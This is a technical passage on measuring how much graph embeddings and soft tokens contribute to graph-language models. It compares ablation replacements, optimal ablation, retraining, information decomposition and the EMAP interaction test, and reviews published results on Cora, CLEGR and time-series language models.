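The networks had learned all of these tasks perfectly, so the differences come from the explanation methods. A method that is good at finding a signal in one place may be poor at finding one that is spread out, and the information in a set of soft tokens could be concentrated in one place or spread out.

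Both experiments used graph neural networks without a language model. To run a similar test on the HarDNN system, an investigator could toss a coin for each paper, add a fixed vector to its node embedding for heads or subtract it for tails, and train the projector on the question "Was it heads?" The abstract contains nothing about the coin, so only the embedding carries the answer. Before calculating any credits, the investigator should confirm that the model answers correctly for new papers and that reversing the sign of the added vector reverses the answer. Otherwise, a low credit for the embedding might be accurate because the model might not be using it.

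The choice of reference can make this test too easy or too hard. If only the embedding differs from the reference, any complete method will give it all the credit, so the abstract needs a reference as well. The question, however, has to stay in the prompt, because if the model needs both the question and the embedding to answer, and the reference removes both, Shapley values will give half the credit to the question.

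A method that still gives much of the credit to the abstract is unreliable for this kind of system. Giving nearly all the credit to the embedding shows only that the method can find a strong signal with one possible source. The original model may use its embeddings differently, and the abstract is usually also a source for a paper's topic, though not for the coin.

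## Ablation and the choice of replacement

An ablation removes or replaces part of a model's input and measures how the output changes. It needs no rule for dividing credit, but the experimenter must choose what replaces the embedding, and that choice can decide the result. When Di Francesco and colleagues set G-Retriever's graph token to zero, its scores on three sets of questions fell by 60 to 82 points. When they used the average token or another example's token instead, no score fell by more than two points. The graph token can therefore appear indispensable or nearly useless, depending on which replacement is tested.

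### Seven ablations

Let A(x, t) be a trained system's accuracy over many papers, where x is a paper's text and t its soft tokens. Each ablation makes a change and compares the resulting accuracy with A(x, t).

| Ablation | Loss it estimates |
|---|---|
| Deleting the soft tokens | A(x, t) − A(x, no tokens) |
| Setting them to zero | A(x, t) − A(x, 0) |
| Using the average tokens t̄ | A(x, t) − A(x, t̄) |
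| Swapping in the tokens t′ of another paper | A(x, t) − average of A(x, t′) over other papers |
| Adding noise ε | A(x, t) − average of A(x, t + ε) over the noise |
| Substituting a trained constant c | A(x, t) − highest A(x, c) for any c |
| Retraining without the embedding | A(x, t) − B(x), where B is the new system's accuracy |

Retraining without the embedding produces a new model, so it measures how well a model could do without that input. The other ablations keep the trained model and measure how much it depends on the embedding, which is what a regulator needs to know when examining past decisions that a lender made with that model. A team deciding whether to keep paying for a graph encoder needs the retraining result, because its alternative is a new model trained without the encoder.

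### Deletion, zeros, averages and noise

Deleting soft tokens also moves the tokens after them. In the prompt with eight tokens before the five soft tokens and 60 after, deletion moves the later tokens five positions closer to the first eight. An investigator can avoid this by leaving the soft tokens in place and blocking all attention to them.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared deleting tokens with blocking attention to them in text classifiers, using the same randomly chosen tokens for both. When RoBERTa, an older language model, classified sentences as positive or negative, deletion lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did. The model could use the same words in both cases, so the difference must come from their positions. Deleting an equal number of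 other tokens, as Zhang and colleagues did when they removed graph sinks, also controls for the shorter sequence.

Zeroing the node embedding leaves the projector's constant b in place, so an investigator who wants a soft token of zeros has to zero the projector's output. Even that token isn't neutral, because it can still receive attention. In a first layer without bias terms, its key is zero, so its attention score is zero. If two other tokens have scores of −2 and −3, the zero token gets 84% of the weight. Zeroing G-Retriever's token also removes the large component that every token shares, which explains how zeroing can do so much more harm than substituting the average.

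The average keeps that component. According to *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), it is the best constant to use if the rest of the model is linear in the embedding and the investigator measures squared error. In other models it can be a bad choice. Suppose the output is z², where z is +1 for half the papers and −1 for the others. The output is always 1, so the differences between papers have no effect on it. But the average of z is 0, so replacing z with its average changes every output from 1 to 0.

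Adding noise to an embedding can leave the original information in place. Suppose every number in an embedding is +1 for a machine-learning paper and −1 for a security paper. One established technique adds random noise with three times the standard deviation of the original values. The sign of a single noisy number still gives the right topic 63% of the time, and the sign of the average of 100 noisy numbers does so 99.96% of the time.

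Li and Janson's results suggest that this happens in practice. They tested GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, such as one asking which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Adding noise of this size to the words naming the subject reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 30.6% to 12.3%. Replacing those words with a constant vector reduced it to 8.7%, even though Li and Janson had trained the constant to limit the damage. The noisy vectors had probably kept some information about the subject.

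### The off-distribution objection

A model that has never received a vector of zeros may respond erratically when one replaces an embedding, in which case the fall in accuracy reflects the disruption as well as any loss of information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with the average colour. An image classifier that had been 76.7% accurate on the original photographs scored 0.5% on the altered ones. A new classifier of the same design, trained on the altered photographs, scored 63.5%, so most of the information needed to recognise the objects was still there.

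Hase and colleagues agree that unfamiliar inputs are a problem but disagree about why. They argue that with a single trained model, the cause of the fall is clear, because the investigator replaced the features and the output changed. They object instead that training doesn't determine how a model responds to inputs unlike its training data. The response depends on accidents such as the random starting weights, which people don't expect an explanation to reflect.

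One example is a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, an investigator replaces it with a mask token. The whole input is now a token that never appeared in training, so the model's output for it is largely arbitrary, yet the investigator measures every word against that output. An investigator can check for the same problem in a graph-language model by training several projectors from different random starts. If zeroing the soft tokens lowers one system's accuracy by 60 points and another's by five, while both are equally accurate on intact prompts, the drop is weak evidence about the embedding.

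Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words from text. Replacing them with zero vectors was up to 10.5 points worse than using the mask token. More surprisingly, averaging the model's predictions over likely replacement words from a second language model was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues interpret larger falls as a sign of more unfamiliar inputs, but that seems doubtful for likely replacement words. If the missing word in "the plot was ___" is "gripping", a likely replacement such as "dull" gives an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning.

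Li and Janson distinguish *deletion*, the loss of information about the actual input, from *spoofing*, the insertion of other information that makes the model treat the input as a different one or as something it has never encountered. In their example, a classifier uses a single component to distinguish two equally common inputs. Without that component's information, the classifier could do no better than give each label a probability of 50%, so it would be right half the time. If the investigator instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label, and its accuracy falls to 0%. Only the first 50 points of that drop reflect lost information. Spoofing causes the rest, even though the inserted value is entirely realistic.

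Taking replacement tokens from real papers therefore avoids strange vectors but not spoofing. The combination of abstract and tokens can also be strange. For example, training never paired HarDNN's abstract with the graph tokens of a paper on sorting algorithms, even though both halves are familiar. Choosing a paper with a similar abstract reduces the conflict, but its tokens may then contain much of the information that the investigator wanted to remove.

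Another remedy is to train the model on examples with missing inputs. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training example with most of its words removed. Accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. For a graph-language model, engineers could replace the graph embedding with a fixed "no graph" vector in some training examples. This method requires changing the training, so it can't be used to explain a model already in use. Li and Janson warn that such training also tends to spread a model's computation over redundant parts, so the embedding may matter less than it would without it.

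### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose using the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the original model's prediction, M(x, a) is its prediction with the constant a in place of the component, and L measures the difference between them. Any replacement that doesn't depend on the input, including a random one, has an average loss at least as high as the best constant's, because its loss is an average of the losses of individual constants. If the average vector gives a loss of ten points and the best constant gives a loss of two, the eight-point difference can't come from lost information, since neither vector contains information about the particular paper.

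They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median component among the model's 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the loss from the optimal replacement was 11% of the loss from zeroing, 18% of the loss from swapping in values from another sentence, and 33% of the loss from averaging. These components are inside the model, so the proportions could be quite different for an embedding fed in from outside. But the results show that the usual methods can exaggerate a component's importance several times over.

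For soft tokens, optimal ablation closely resembles training a constant soft prompt. If the language model is frozen, both methods search for one good vector, though Li and Janson's search aims to reproduce the original model's predictions, while a soft prompt is trained on the correct answers. Because the methods are so similar, Di Francesco and colleagues' learned constant, which matched G-Retriever on all three datasets, is much better evidence than the result with zeros. The methods differ more if engineers have also trained LoRA weights, because optimal ablation leaves those weights unchanged, whereas training a new system with a constant prompt changes them.

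The search for a* requires gradients through the whole language model and may stop at a constant that isn't the best, which would overstate the loss. The result also holds only for one set of inputs, since the best constant for computer-science papers may be a poor one for biomedical papers. Finally, the result describes a model given the most helpful replacement possible. If a bank's model lost its graph encoder in an outage, it would get that replacement only if the engineers had planned for it.

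### Compensation by later layers

A small loss can also be misleading, because every layer adds to the same running total and a later layer can supply what an earlier one did not.

Suppose an early layer adds the graph's clue g to the total, and a later layer adds max(0, t − g), where t is the abstract's clue. If both clues are 1, the total is 1 + 0 = 1, all of it from the graph. If an investigator sets g to zero, the later layer adds 1 and the total is still 1. The ablation shows that the answer didn't require the embedding, even though the original calculation used it.

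Removing the text as well can expose this kind of substitution, but the comparison needs care. Di Francesco and colleagues describe the graph information in one version of their redesigned system as "masked" by the written graph. On WebQSP, a set of questions about a knowledge graph, using another graph's information in the token lowered the score by 1.97 points with the text present and 2.27 points without it. Only the second drop passed their two-point threshold, but the 0.3-point difference between the drops is far too small to show that the text masked the graph information.

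### Removal followed by retraining

Hooker and colleagues devised ROAR ("remove and retrain") to compare attribution methods. It allows the most compensation possible, because a whole new model adapts to the change. They replaced the pixels that a method ranked highest in each picture with the average colour, then trained a new network on the altered pictures. A better ranking should cause a larger drop in accuracy.

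Retraining deals with unfamiliar inputs, but it can require training many networks. Hooker and colleagues' design required 1,350, with five training runs for each combination of 18 rankings, five levels of removal and three datasets. The retrained networks also differ from the one that produced the rankings. And if two features contain the same information, removing either may have no effect, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge.

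Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that a ROAR score can improve for reasons unrelated to the original model. They blurred the attribution maps before deciding which pixels to remove. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 74 of 81 with another. Part of the reason is that removing connected patches of a picture lowers accuracy more than removing scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, removing half the pixels at random left a retrained network 71% accurate, but removing a random rectangle of the same area left it 28% accurate.

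Removing an entire embedding and retraining avoids the ranking and takes only a few training runs. The result still depends on what the remaining data contain and what the new model learns from them. This test suits the team deciding whether to keep its graph encoder, but the regulator can't use it to find out why the old model turned down an applicant.

### One system, five losses

The invented system that scores 1,000 papers by 3t + g shows how much these answers can differ. Half the papers are about machine learning and half about security. As before, the abstract decides the answer for 900 of them, and the embedding's clue g is right for 80% of papers on each topic. Suppose the soft tokens have a fixed part that prepares the model to name a topic and another part that encodes g. Without the fixed part, the model often summarises the abstract instead and names the topic correctly for only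 600 papers.

| Change | Correct papers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 980 | – |
| Zeros | 600 | 38 points |
| Tokens from a paper on the other topic | 920 | 6 points |
| Average tokens | 950 | 3 points |
| Retraining without the embedding | 975 | 0.5 points |
| Tokens from a paper on the same topic | 980 | 0 points |

Replacing the tokens with zeros removes their fixed part, so the 38-point loss mostly measures how badly the system does without its usual prompt. Replacing them with the average tokens keeps the fixed part but sets g to zero, which leaves the system guessing on the 100 papers with unclear abstracts. The embedding's clue therefore adds three points for this trained system. After retraining, the loss is still only half a point, as in the original example.

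Tokens from the other topic give the wrong clue for 80 of the 100 unclear papers, so the model gets only 20 right. Three of the six points lost come from removing the correct clue, and the other three come from following a wrong one. This swap is a good way to test whether the model responds to the topic in the embedding. Investigators can also test this by counting how often the answer changes to the other paper's topic.

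Tokens from the same topic test whether the model uses anything more specific. Here the clue is still right 80% of the time, so the number of correct answers stays the same on average. But 16 papers that were right become wrong and another 16 that were wrong become right. Each paper's answer can depend on its own embedding even when accuracy doesn't change, so an investigator should count changed answers too. A swap that ignores topic mixes both effects:

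loss = p × loss within topics + (1 − p) × loss between topics

where p is the chance that the two papers share a topic. With two equal topics, that gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3 points. With 40 topics, most swaps would be between topics.

Swaps can also change more than the investigator intended. Di Francesco and colleagues' redesigned encoder receives the question as well as the graph, so a token from another example also carries information about that example's question. They therefore also recomputed tokens using another graph and the original question. In a version whose encoder received no features of the graph's entities, swapping the whole token lowered accuracy on questions about scenes by 9.6 points, while swapping only the graph raised it by 0.35 points. The model was using the token's information about the question, which was already in the prompt as text.

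Another version, which left the question out of the encoder's input, shows spoofing in a real system. On WebQSP, replacing the token with the average token lowered the score by only 0.06 points, but replacing it with another example's token lowered the score by 3.69. The wrong token could mislead the model even though the model did almost as well without the right one.

### A paired interval for the loss

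Because an ablation tests the same papers before and after the change, its uncertainty depends on how many answers change. For each paper, let dᵢ be 1 if the answer goes from right to wrong, −1 if it goes from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. With n papers, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the loss is

d̄ ± 1.96 × s / √n

where d̄ is the average of the dᵢ and s is their standard deviation. With the average tokens, 40 of the 1,000 papers go from right to wrong and ten go from wrong to right. This gives d̄ = 0.03 and s = 0.22, so the interval runs from 1.6 to 4.4 points.

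Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of papers can hide a real effect. Suppose the system's accuracy were 70% before the change and 67% after it, with the same 50 answers changing. The paired interval would still be 1.6 to 4.4 points, but the unpaired one would be −1.1 to 7.1, which includes zero. If the replacement is random, the investigator should try several for each paper and average the results before calculating dᵢ. Papers that cite each other may also tend to fail together, in which case the true interval is wider.

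A loss near zero should also be reported with an interval. For the swap within topics, the interval runs from −1.1 to 1.1 points, so the experiment rules out a large average loss but not a loss of one point. *Agentic Graph Token Reasoning* (2026), which ablates several types of graph token, reports that removing the tokens for neighbouring nodes hurts classification most, but that several of the differences on its samples of 1,000 nodes are within measurement noise. If a tenth of the answers change in a sample of that size, the interval extends about two points either way.

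Retraining adds another source of variation, since another training run might have given 970 or 980 correct answers. If the old and new systems made unrelated errors on the 100 unclear papers, the interval for the half-point loss would run from −0.7 to 1.7 points, but that covers only the choice of papers. Hase and colleagues account for both sources by resampling their test examples and training runs together 100,000 times and recalculating the difference each time.

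When Di Francesco and colleagues evaluated the same weights twice in separate processes, the WebQSP score changed by 1.04 points. They therefore count an effect only if it exceeds two points and passes McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that changed in each direction. With G-Retriever's average token, the WebQSP score fell by 1.84 points, or about 30 of 1,628 questions. This loss passed the test but not the two-point threshold, so it is weak evidence for a small effect rather than evidence of no effect.

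### Molecules and proteins

The same problems of interpretation arise outside citation graphs. *Entropy-Guided Dynamic Tokens for Graph-LLM Alignment in Molecular Understanding* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about molecules using text, a graph of each molecule's atoms and bonds, and its three-dimensional shape. Removing the shape lowered accuracy on the MoleculeQA test from 68.3% to 65.1%. Removing the graph lowered it more, so the paper concludes that the graph is essential and the shape complementary.

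The meaning of the 3.2-point loss depends on how the researchers removed the shape. If they trained a new model without it, the loss estimates how much the shape adds to what a model can learn from the other inputs. If they switched it off in the finished model, some of the loss may come from disrupting that model. Calling the shape "essential" would require evidence from retraining, because one model can depend heavily on an input that another could do without.

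*ADT* (2026) tests a system that converts a protein's structure into tokens and then reconstructs the structure from them. The researchers kept each protein's amino acid sequence but shuffled the structure tokens among the amino acids. They scored each reconstruction by how well the distances between nearby atoms matched the real structure, with 1 being perfect. Shuffling lowered the score from 0.897 to 0.310 on CASP14, a standard test set, and from 0.897 to 0.323 on CASP15.

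Shuffling the tokens has some advantages over replacing them with zeros. All the tokens are real, and their average over the protein stays the same, so the collapse shows that the decoder depends on which token belongs to which amino acid. But every misplaced token also supplies wrong information, so the collapse doesn't measure how well the decoder would do with no structural information. Swapping G-Retriever's token had little effect, but its prompt also contained the graph as text. The protein decoder's prompt contains no written description of the structure, and its task is to reconstruct a shape rather than answer questions in words.

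## When the embedding and the text carry the same information

If a paper's abstract and its embedding both reveal the topic, ablating either one alone may barely affect performance, even though the model would fail if both were ablated. The embedding's contribution then depends on whether the text is present, so it has no single value.

### Three values for one embedding

Suppose a team trains four versions of a system that names a paper's topic. The figures are invented:

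| Inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Embedding only | 86% |
| Text only | 86% |
| Both | 90% |

Removing the embedding from the full system lowers the score by 90 − 86 = 4 points. Adding it to a system with neither input raises the score by 86 − 10 = 76 points. The embedding's Shapley value is the average of the two, (76 + 4) / 2 = 40 points. All three values are the same for the text.

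The 4-point loss from removing the embedding matters to a team that already has abstracts, and the 76-point gain from using the embedding alone matters to a team whose papers have none. No change to the system would produce a difference of 40 points, which is the Shapley value of each input. But the two Shapley values add up to the total gain of 80, whereas the losses from removing each input add up to 8 and the gains from using each alone add up to 152.

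The opposite can also happen when the two inputs are useful only together. Suppose a system must decide whether a paper belongs to the same subject area as most of the papers it cites. The text shows only the paper's own area, and the embedding shows only the area of its neighbours. There are two areas, and all four combinations are equally common. The system is right 50% of the time with either input alone and 100% of the time with both. The embedding therefore contributes 50 points when measured by removal, 25 by Shapley value and zero when tested alone, so an investigator who ran only the last test would conclude that it was useless.

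Subtracting the two separate gains from the joint gain distinguishes these cases. The result is 80 − 76 − 76 = −72 in the first example and 50 − 0 − 0 = 50 in the second. A negative result suggests that the inputs carry overlapping information, and a positive one suggests that some of the gain requires both inputs. A result near zero is ambiguous because the two effects could cancel out.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

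*Partial information decomposition* is an attempt to measure the overlap and the mutual dependence separately. Let Y be the topic, X₁ the text and X₂ the embedding. The method splits the mutual information into four parts:

I(Y; X₁) = R + U₁
I(Y; X₂) = R + U₂
I(Y; X₁, X₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is redundant information, which either input provides on its own. U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to each input, and S is synergistic information, which only the two together provide. The three equations have four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of the parts, usually R, and they have not agreed on a definition.

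Sometimes the definition doesn't matter. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that if no part can be negative, then

I(Y; X₁) + I(Y; X₂) − I(Y; X₁, X₂) ≤ R ≤ the smaller of I(Y; X₁) and I(Y; X₂)

If both inputs are copies of a one-bit answer, both limits equal 1 bit and all the information is redundant. In the question about matching subject areas, each input alone provides 0 bits, so R is 0 and the whole bit is synergy.

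In other cases, the data don't determine R. Suppose a paper counts as security research only if two clues are present, one in the text and one in the embedding, and each clue independently has a 50% chance of being present. Each clue provides 0.31 bits about the answer and the pair provides 0.81, so R can be anything from 0 to 0.31. If R is 0, each clue has 0.31 bits of unique information and 0.19 bits are synergy, while if R is 0.31, neither clue has any unique information and 0.50 bits are synergy. The data therefore can't settle whether the embedding supplies something the text doesn't.

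Intuition doesn't settle the matter. A "no" from either clue rules out security, which looks like overlap, but the clues have nothing to do with each other. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) turns this tension into a theorem. It starts from three reasonable rules:

1. Redundancy is never negative.
2. Independent inputs have no redundant information about the pair of their own values.
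3. Making the target more detailed never lowers the redundancy.

The answer in the example follows from the pair of clues and is less detailed than the pair, so its redundancy can't exceed the pair's, which is zero. Counting the shared "no" as overlap therefore requires giving up one of the rules.

Established measures disagree about how much information is unique to each input. In one example in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025), four measures give zero unique information for both inputs, while three others count nearly all the information each input provides as unique. One of those three also gives a negative value for redundancy.

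Even a measure that researchers agreed on would describe the variables, not how the model works. If Y is the correct topic, the language model plays no part in the calculation. If Y is the model's answer and the two inputs always agree, the result will be redundancy whether the model read the text, the embedding or both. To find out which it read, researchers need inputs that disagree, which they can create, for example, by pairing a text with the embedding from another example.

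### A test for interaction

A narrower question has a definite answer: does the model's accuracy depend on combining the two inputs, or would adding up a separate score for each do as well? Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, propose a test called *empirical multimodally-additive projection*, or EMAP. An investigator runs the trained model on every text paired with every embedding, including the mismatched pairs, and replaces the score of paper i with

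f̂(tᵢ, vᵢ) = average over j of f(tᵢ, vⱼ) + average over j of f(tⱼ, vᵢ) − average of f over all pairs

The approximation adds a score that depends only on the text to a score that depends only on the embedding. Over all the pairs, no other sum of this kind comes closer to the model's own scores in squared error. If accuracy falls when the approximation replaces the model's scores, the model was benefiting from an interaction between the text and the embedding.

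The invented system scores papers by 3t + g, which is a sum, so EMAP returns every score unchanged. A system for the question about matching areas might score papers by the product tg instead. If +1 and −1 are equally common for both clues, every average EMAP takes is zero, so every paper gets a score of zero and the scores give no basis for choosing an answer.

A system that loses nothing under EMAP may still need its embedding, as the 3t + g system does for the 100 papers with unclear abstracts. The result also doesn't rule out synergy in the information-theoretic sense. In the security example, with each clue written as 0 or 1, the score t + g − 1.5 is positive only when both clues are 1. A sum therefore gets every case right, even though at least 0.19 bits are synergistic. Hessel and Lee point out that sums can reproduce all 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two yes-or-no inputs except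 "the inputs match" and "the inputs differ".

EMAP was first tested on tasks that require an interaction between two inputs. It lowered a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8% on an artificial task that depended on the product of two vectors. It also lowered the accuracy of LXMERT, one of the picture-and-text models in the MM-SHAP experiments, from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0, a set of questions about pictures designed so that neither the question nor the picture is enough on its own.

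EMAP made practically no difference on six of seven tasks built from posts on Instagram, Twitter and Reddit. In one task, judging the sentiment of tweets with pictures, the best model scored 80.9%, the additive version of that model 80.7%, and a simple additive model 76.1%. The best model's lead over the simple one therefore didn't come from an ability to relate pictures to words, although researchers would ordinarily explain the gap that way.

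Applying EMAP to a graph-language model would mean running every abstract with every paper's graph tokens and recording the log-probability of each subject area. For 500 papers, that is 250,000 runs. The mismatched pairs are open to the off-distribution objection, so a large fall in accuracy would be hard to interpret. Finding no fall would be easier to trust, because it would mean that a sum of separate scores for the abstract and the graph tokens matched the model's accuracy on the real papers.

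### Text alone, graph alone and both

*A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (Petkar, K and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison close to the one in the invented table, using six real datasets. Its text-only system is a *soft-prompted* language model, which receives each item's text plus ten trained vectors that are the same for every item. Its combined system is GraphToken with a GraphSAGE encoder, which replaces those vectors with ten graph tokens. The paper also tests GraphSAGE with no language model. Both language-model systems below use Llama 3 8B, and the figures are averages over five training runs.

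| Dataset | GraphSAGE alone | Text only | Text and graph tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arxiv (papers) | 73.0% | 76.0% | 75.5% |
| History (books) | 83.2% | 85.0% | 85.9% |
| Computers (products) | 93.1% | 74.3% | 76.1% |
| Photo (products) | 96.5% | 74.9% | 76.6% |
| Cora (papers) | 87.3% | 28.7% | 86.7% |
| CiteSeer (papers) | 72.3% | 18.2% | 53.2% |

Arxiv and History look like the first invented example. The graph network and the text each did well alone, and combining them added at most a point. On Arxiv the combined system was half a point worse, which is about as large as the variation between training runs. Because the team trained the text-only system separately, the comparison doesn't show that the combined system ignored its graph tokens.

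Petkar and colleagues call the first four datasets "semantically sufficient", meaning that the text alone is enough. This is hard to accept for Computers and Photo, where GraphSAGE beat the text-only system by about 20 points. The graph encoder's inputs evidently contained a lot of information that the combined system's answers did not reflect.

The paper calls Cora and CiteSeer "structurally sufficient" because GraphSAGE does well on them and the text-only system fails. But GraphSAGE's starting vectors usually come from the text of the papers in these datasets, so its 87.3% on Cora reflects both words and citations and doesn't show that citations alone would be enough.

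For Cora and CiteSeer, the researchers also trained a linear probe on the projector's output, and its accuracy nearly matched that of the full TEA-GLM and GraphToken systems. This closeness is better evidence than the correlation of 0.96 between the two sets of accuracies. The full systems scored 82–87% on Cora and 42–53% on CiteSeer, so any method that did much better on Cora would produce a high correlation. The close match means that the topic could be read off the graph tokens without a language model, though the language model may also have had access to the topic from the abstract.

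### Questions about imaginary subways

To test whether models can combine the two sources, Petkar and colleagues built CLEGR, a benchmark of 1,000 artificial subway maps that average about 27 stations each. Half the maps have 22,000 factual questions, such as what music plays at a given station. The other half have 32,248 reasoning questions, such as finding the shortest route between two stations that avoids dirty ones. Because the maps are fictional, no model can answer from memory.

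All the systems did well on the factual questions. On the reasoning questions, TEA-GLM and GraphToken did about as well as soft-prompted models without graph tokens, and the same was true on maps nearly three times as large. G-Retriever did worse, perhaps because it retrieved the wrong part of the map.

Results were more mixed in a second version about computer networks. With Llama 3 8B, GraphToken scored 52.3% on the reasoning questions, the soft-prompted model 48.2% and TEA-GLM 47.9%. GraphToken's four-point lead over the soft-prompted model is larger than the typical variation between runs, so the finding of no gain fits TEA-GLM better than GraphToken.

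The benchmark is also less suited to its purpose than its designers suggest. Every prompt contains complete tables of the stations and the connections between them, although the designers intended the questions to be unanswerable from one source. Because the text already describes the whole map, a graph token can't add information about it, only make that information easier to use. In these systems, the encoder also averages all the stations into a single vector before projecting it, which probably preserves little about the route between two particular stations.

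CLEGR shows that these graph tokens rarely help a model reason about a graph it can already read in the text. Leaving the connections out of the text would test whether the model can get them from the tokens.

### Removing structure but keeping the vector

Xu, You and Ma (2025), in *When Structure Doesn't Help*, took information about links out of the embeddings in stages. They began with LLaGA's full template. One alternative kept a random sample of direct neighbours but dropped the tree and the position descriptions. Another kept only the central node. The figures are accuracies at classifying nodes:

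| Dataset | LLaGA's template | Neighbours without arrangement | Central node only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88.1% | 88.6% | 85.4% |
| CiteSeer | 80.3% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| PubMed | 92.6% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| arXiv | 75.7% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| Products | 83.5% | 83.9% | 80.1% |
| School | 66.4% | 82.0% | 91.1% |
| Roman Empire | 48.6% | 59.7% | 62.2% |
| Amazon Ratings | 41.0% | 41.7% | 40.4% |

The tree and its position descriptions gave no consistent benefit on any kind of data. The links still determine which papers are in the sample for the second template, so Xu and colleagues overstate when they call it structure-free. The last two columns show that including the sampled neighbours added about three points on Cora, two and a half on CiteSeer, nearly four on Products, one on arXiv and nothing on PubMed.

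In School, a collection of university web pages, using a page's neighbours made results worse. A page about a course often links to a page about a teacher, so the neighbours' categories are a poor guide to the page's own.

For predicting links, unarranged neighbours worked better than LLaGA's template on five of the six datasets. The comparison didn't include the central nodes alone, but Chen and colleagues had earlier found that LLaGA scored 14 points lower on PubMed links without neighbours. So which neighbours a paper has can matter a good deal for this task, even if their arrangement doesn't.

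A second experiment replaced the graph neural network in GraphToken with a plain network that transforms each node's vector separately. The plain network's accuracy on Cora was 87.1%, against 87.6% and 88.3% for two standard graph networks. On PubMed and School it did better than both. The plain network still received a sequence of nodes, so the change removed the mixing of neighbours' vectors but not necessarily the neighbours themselves.

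The paper extends the argument to molecules, where the evidence is weaker. On a dataset about whether compounds can enter the brain, the best graph network beat the plain one by almost six points. On another about HIV, all four designs scored between 96.8% and 96.9% with hardly any variation between runs, as would happen if every model always gave the most common answer.

None of these experiments removes the vector. As in the original LLaGA, the model gets the paper's own text only as an embedding. The results support the claim that structure adds little to these embeddings. Showing that the embeddings themselves add little would require an experiment like the soft-prompted comparison, which removes the whole vector and keeps the text.

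### Two results for Cora

The two studies seem to contradict each other. A model that received only the central paper's text scored 28.7% on Cora in one and 85.4% in the other. Their set-ups differ in several ways:

| | Petkar and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28.7% | 85.4% |
| Form of the paper's text | Title and abstract in the prompt | Embedding from a text encoder |
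| What training changes | Ten vectors, the same for every paper | A projector for the text embedding |
| Training | One pass through the data | Five passes through 80% of the papers |
| Language model | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 7B |

The low score can't be due to a lack of information in the text, because the text embedding is computed from the paper's own text and was enough for 85%. In another test by Xu and colleagues, embeddings of titles alone, together with those of neighbours, still gave 82–84%. A weak language model is also an unlikely cause. Llama 3 is the newer of the two, and the same soft-prompted set-up scored 76.0% on Arxiv, where it had to choose among 40 subjects instead of seven.

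The form of the input and the training are more likely explanations. A projector can learn to turn each text embedding into a vector that almost identifies the topic by itself, so the language model has little left to do. Ten fixed vectors can only influence how the model processes the abstract. They also had few examples to learn from on Cora, which has 2,708 papers, while Arxiv has about 60 times as many.

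The scoring method may have contributed to the low text-only scores. An answer counted as correct only if it began with the right label, so a model that understood the paper but phrased its reply differently would get no credit. A second language model, Phi-3, scored 29.7% from text alone, almost the same as Llama. Both models could have reached such similar scores by giving nearly every paper the same common label. On CiteSeer, which has six categories, both scored about 18%, barely above guessing. Reading a sample of the answers would be a quick check, and training the ten vectors for longer would be another.

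GraphToken complicates this explanation because it reached 86.7% with the same prompt, single pass and scoring. Its tokens differ from paper to paper and carry information from each paper's own words, which may have made the labels easier to learn during training.

On Cora, neighbours add about three points in the comparison among templates, which all include the paper's own text as an embedding. The 58-point gap between GraphToken and the text-only system, whatever its cause, is a poor estimate of what citations contribute.

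### Removing the language model

An investigator can also do the reverse by keeping the vectors and removing the language model. Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* with three systems that forecast a series, such as electricity use, from its earlier values. Each system turns the numbers into vectors, passes them through a language model, and converts the result into a forecast with a final trained layer. The researchers either sent the vectors straight to the final layer or replaced the language model with a single attention layer or a single transformer layer, then retrained the resulting system.

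They used 13 datasets and two measures of error, which makes 26 comparisons for each system. Time-LLM lost to at least one of its three simpler versions in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. This way of counting favours the simpler versions, because if all four versions of a system were equally good, one of the three simpler ones would still come first in about three-quarters of the comparisons, or 19 or 20. Only the result for Time-LLM is far above that. Removing Time-LLM's language model outright lowered the error in 16 comparisons and raised it in nine, with one tie.

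Even on this stricter reading, the language models did little to justify the extra training time. Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train on weather data with the language model and about two minutes without it.

Tan and colleagues ran two further tests of whether the language model's pretraining on text helped. First, they replaced CALF's pretrained weights with random ones and trained the whole model on the series. This version had the lowest error in eight of 16 comparisons, while the original had the lowest in three. Second, they shuffled the input values. The forecasts got worse, but no more so with a language model than without one, so the language models showed no special ability to use the order of the values.

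*Chronicle* (2026) takes these findings as a sign that attaching time series to an existing language model is fundamentally limited, and instead trains a single model on text and time series from the start. Three systems are too few to support such a broad conclusion, and later evidence is more favourable to language models.

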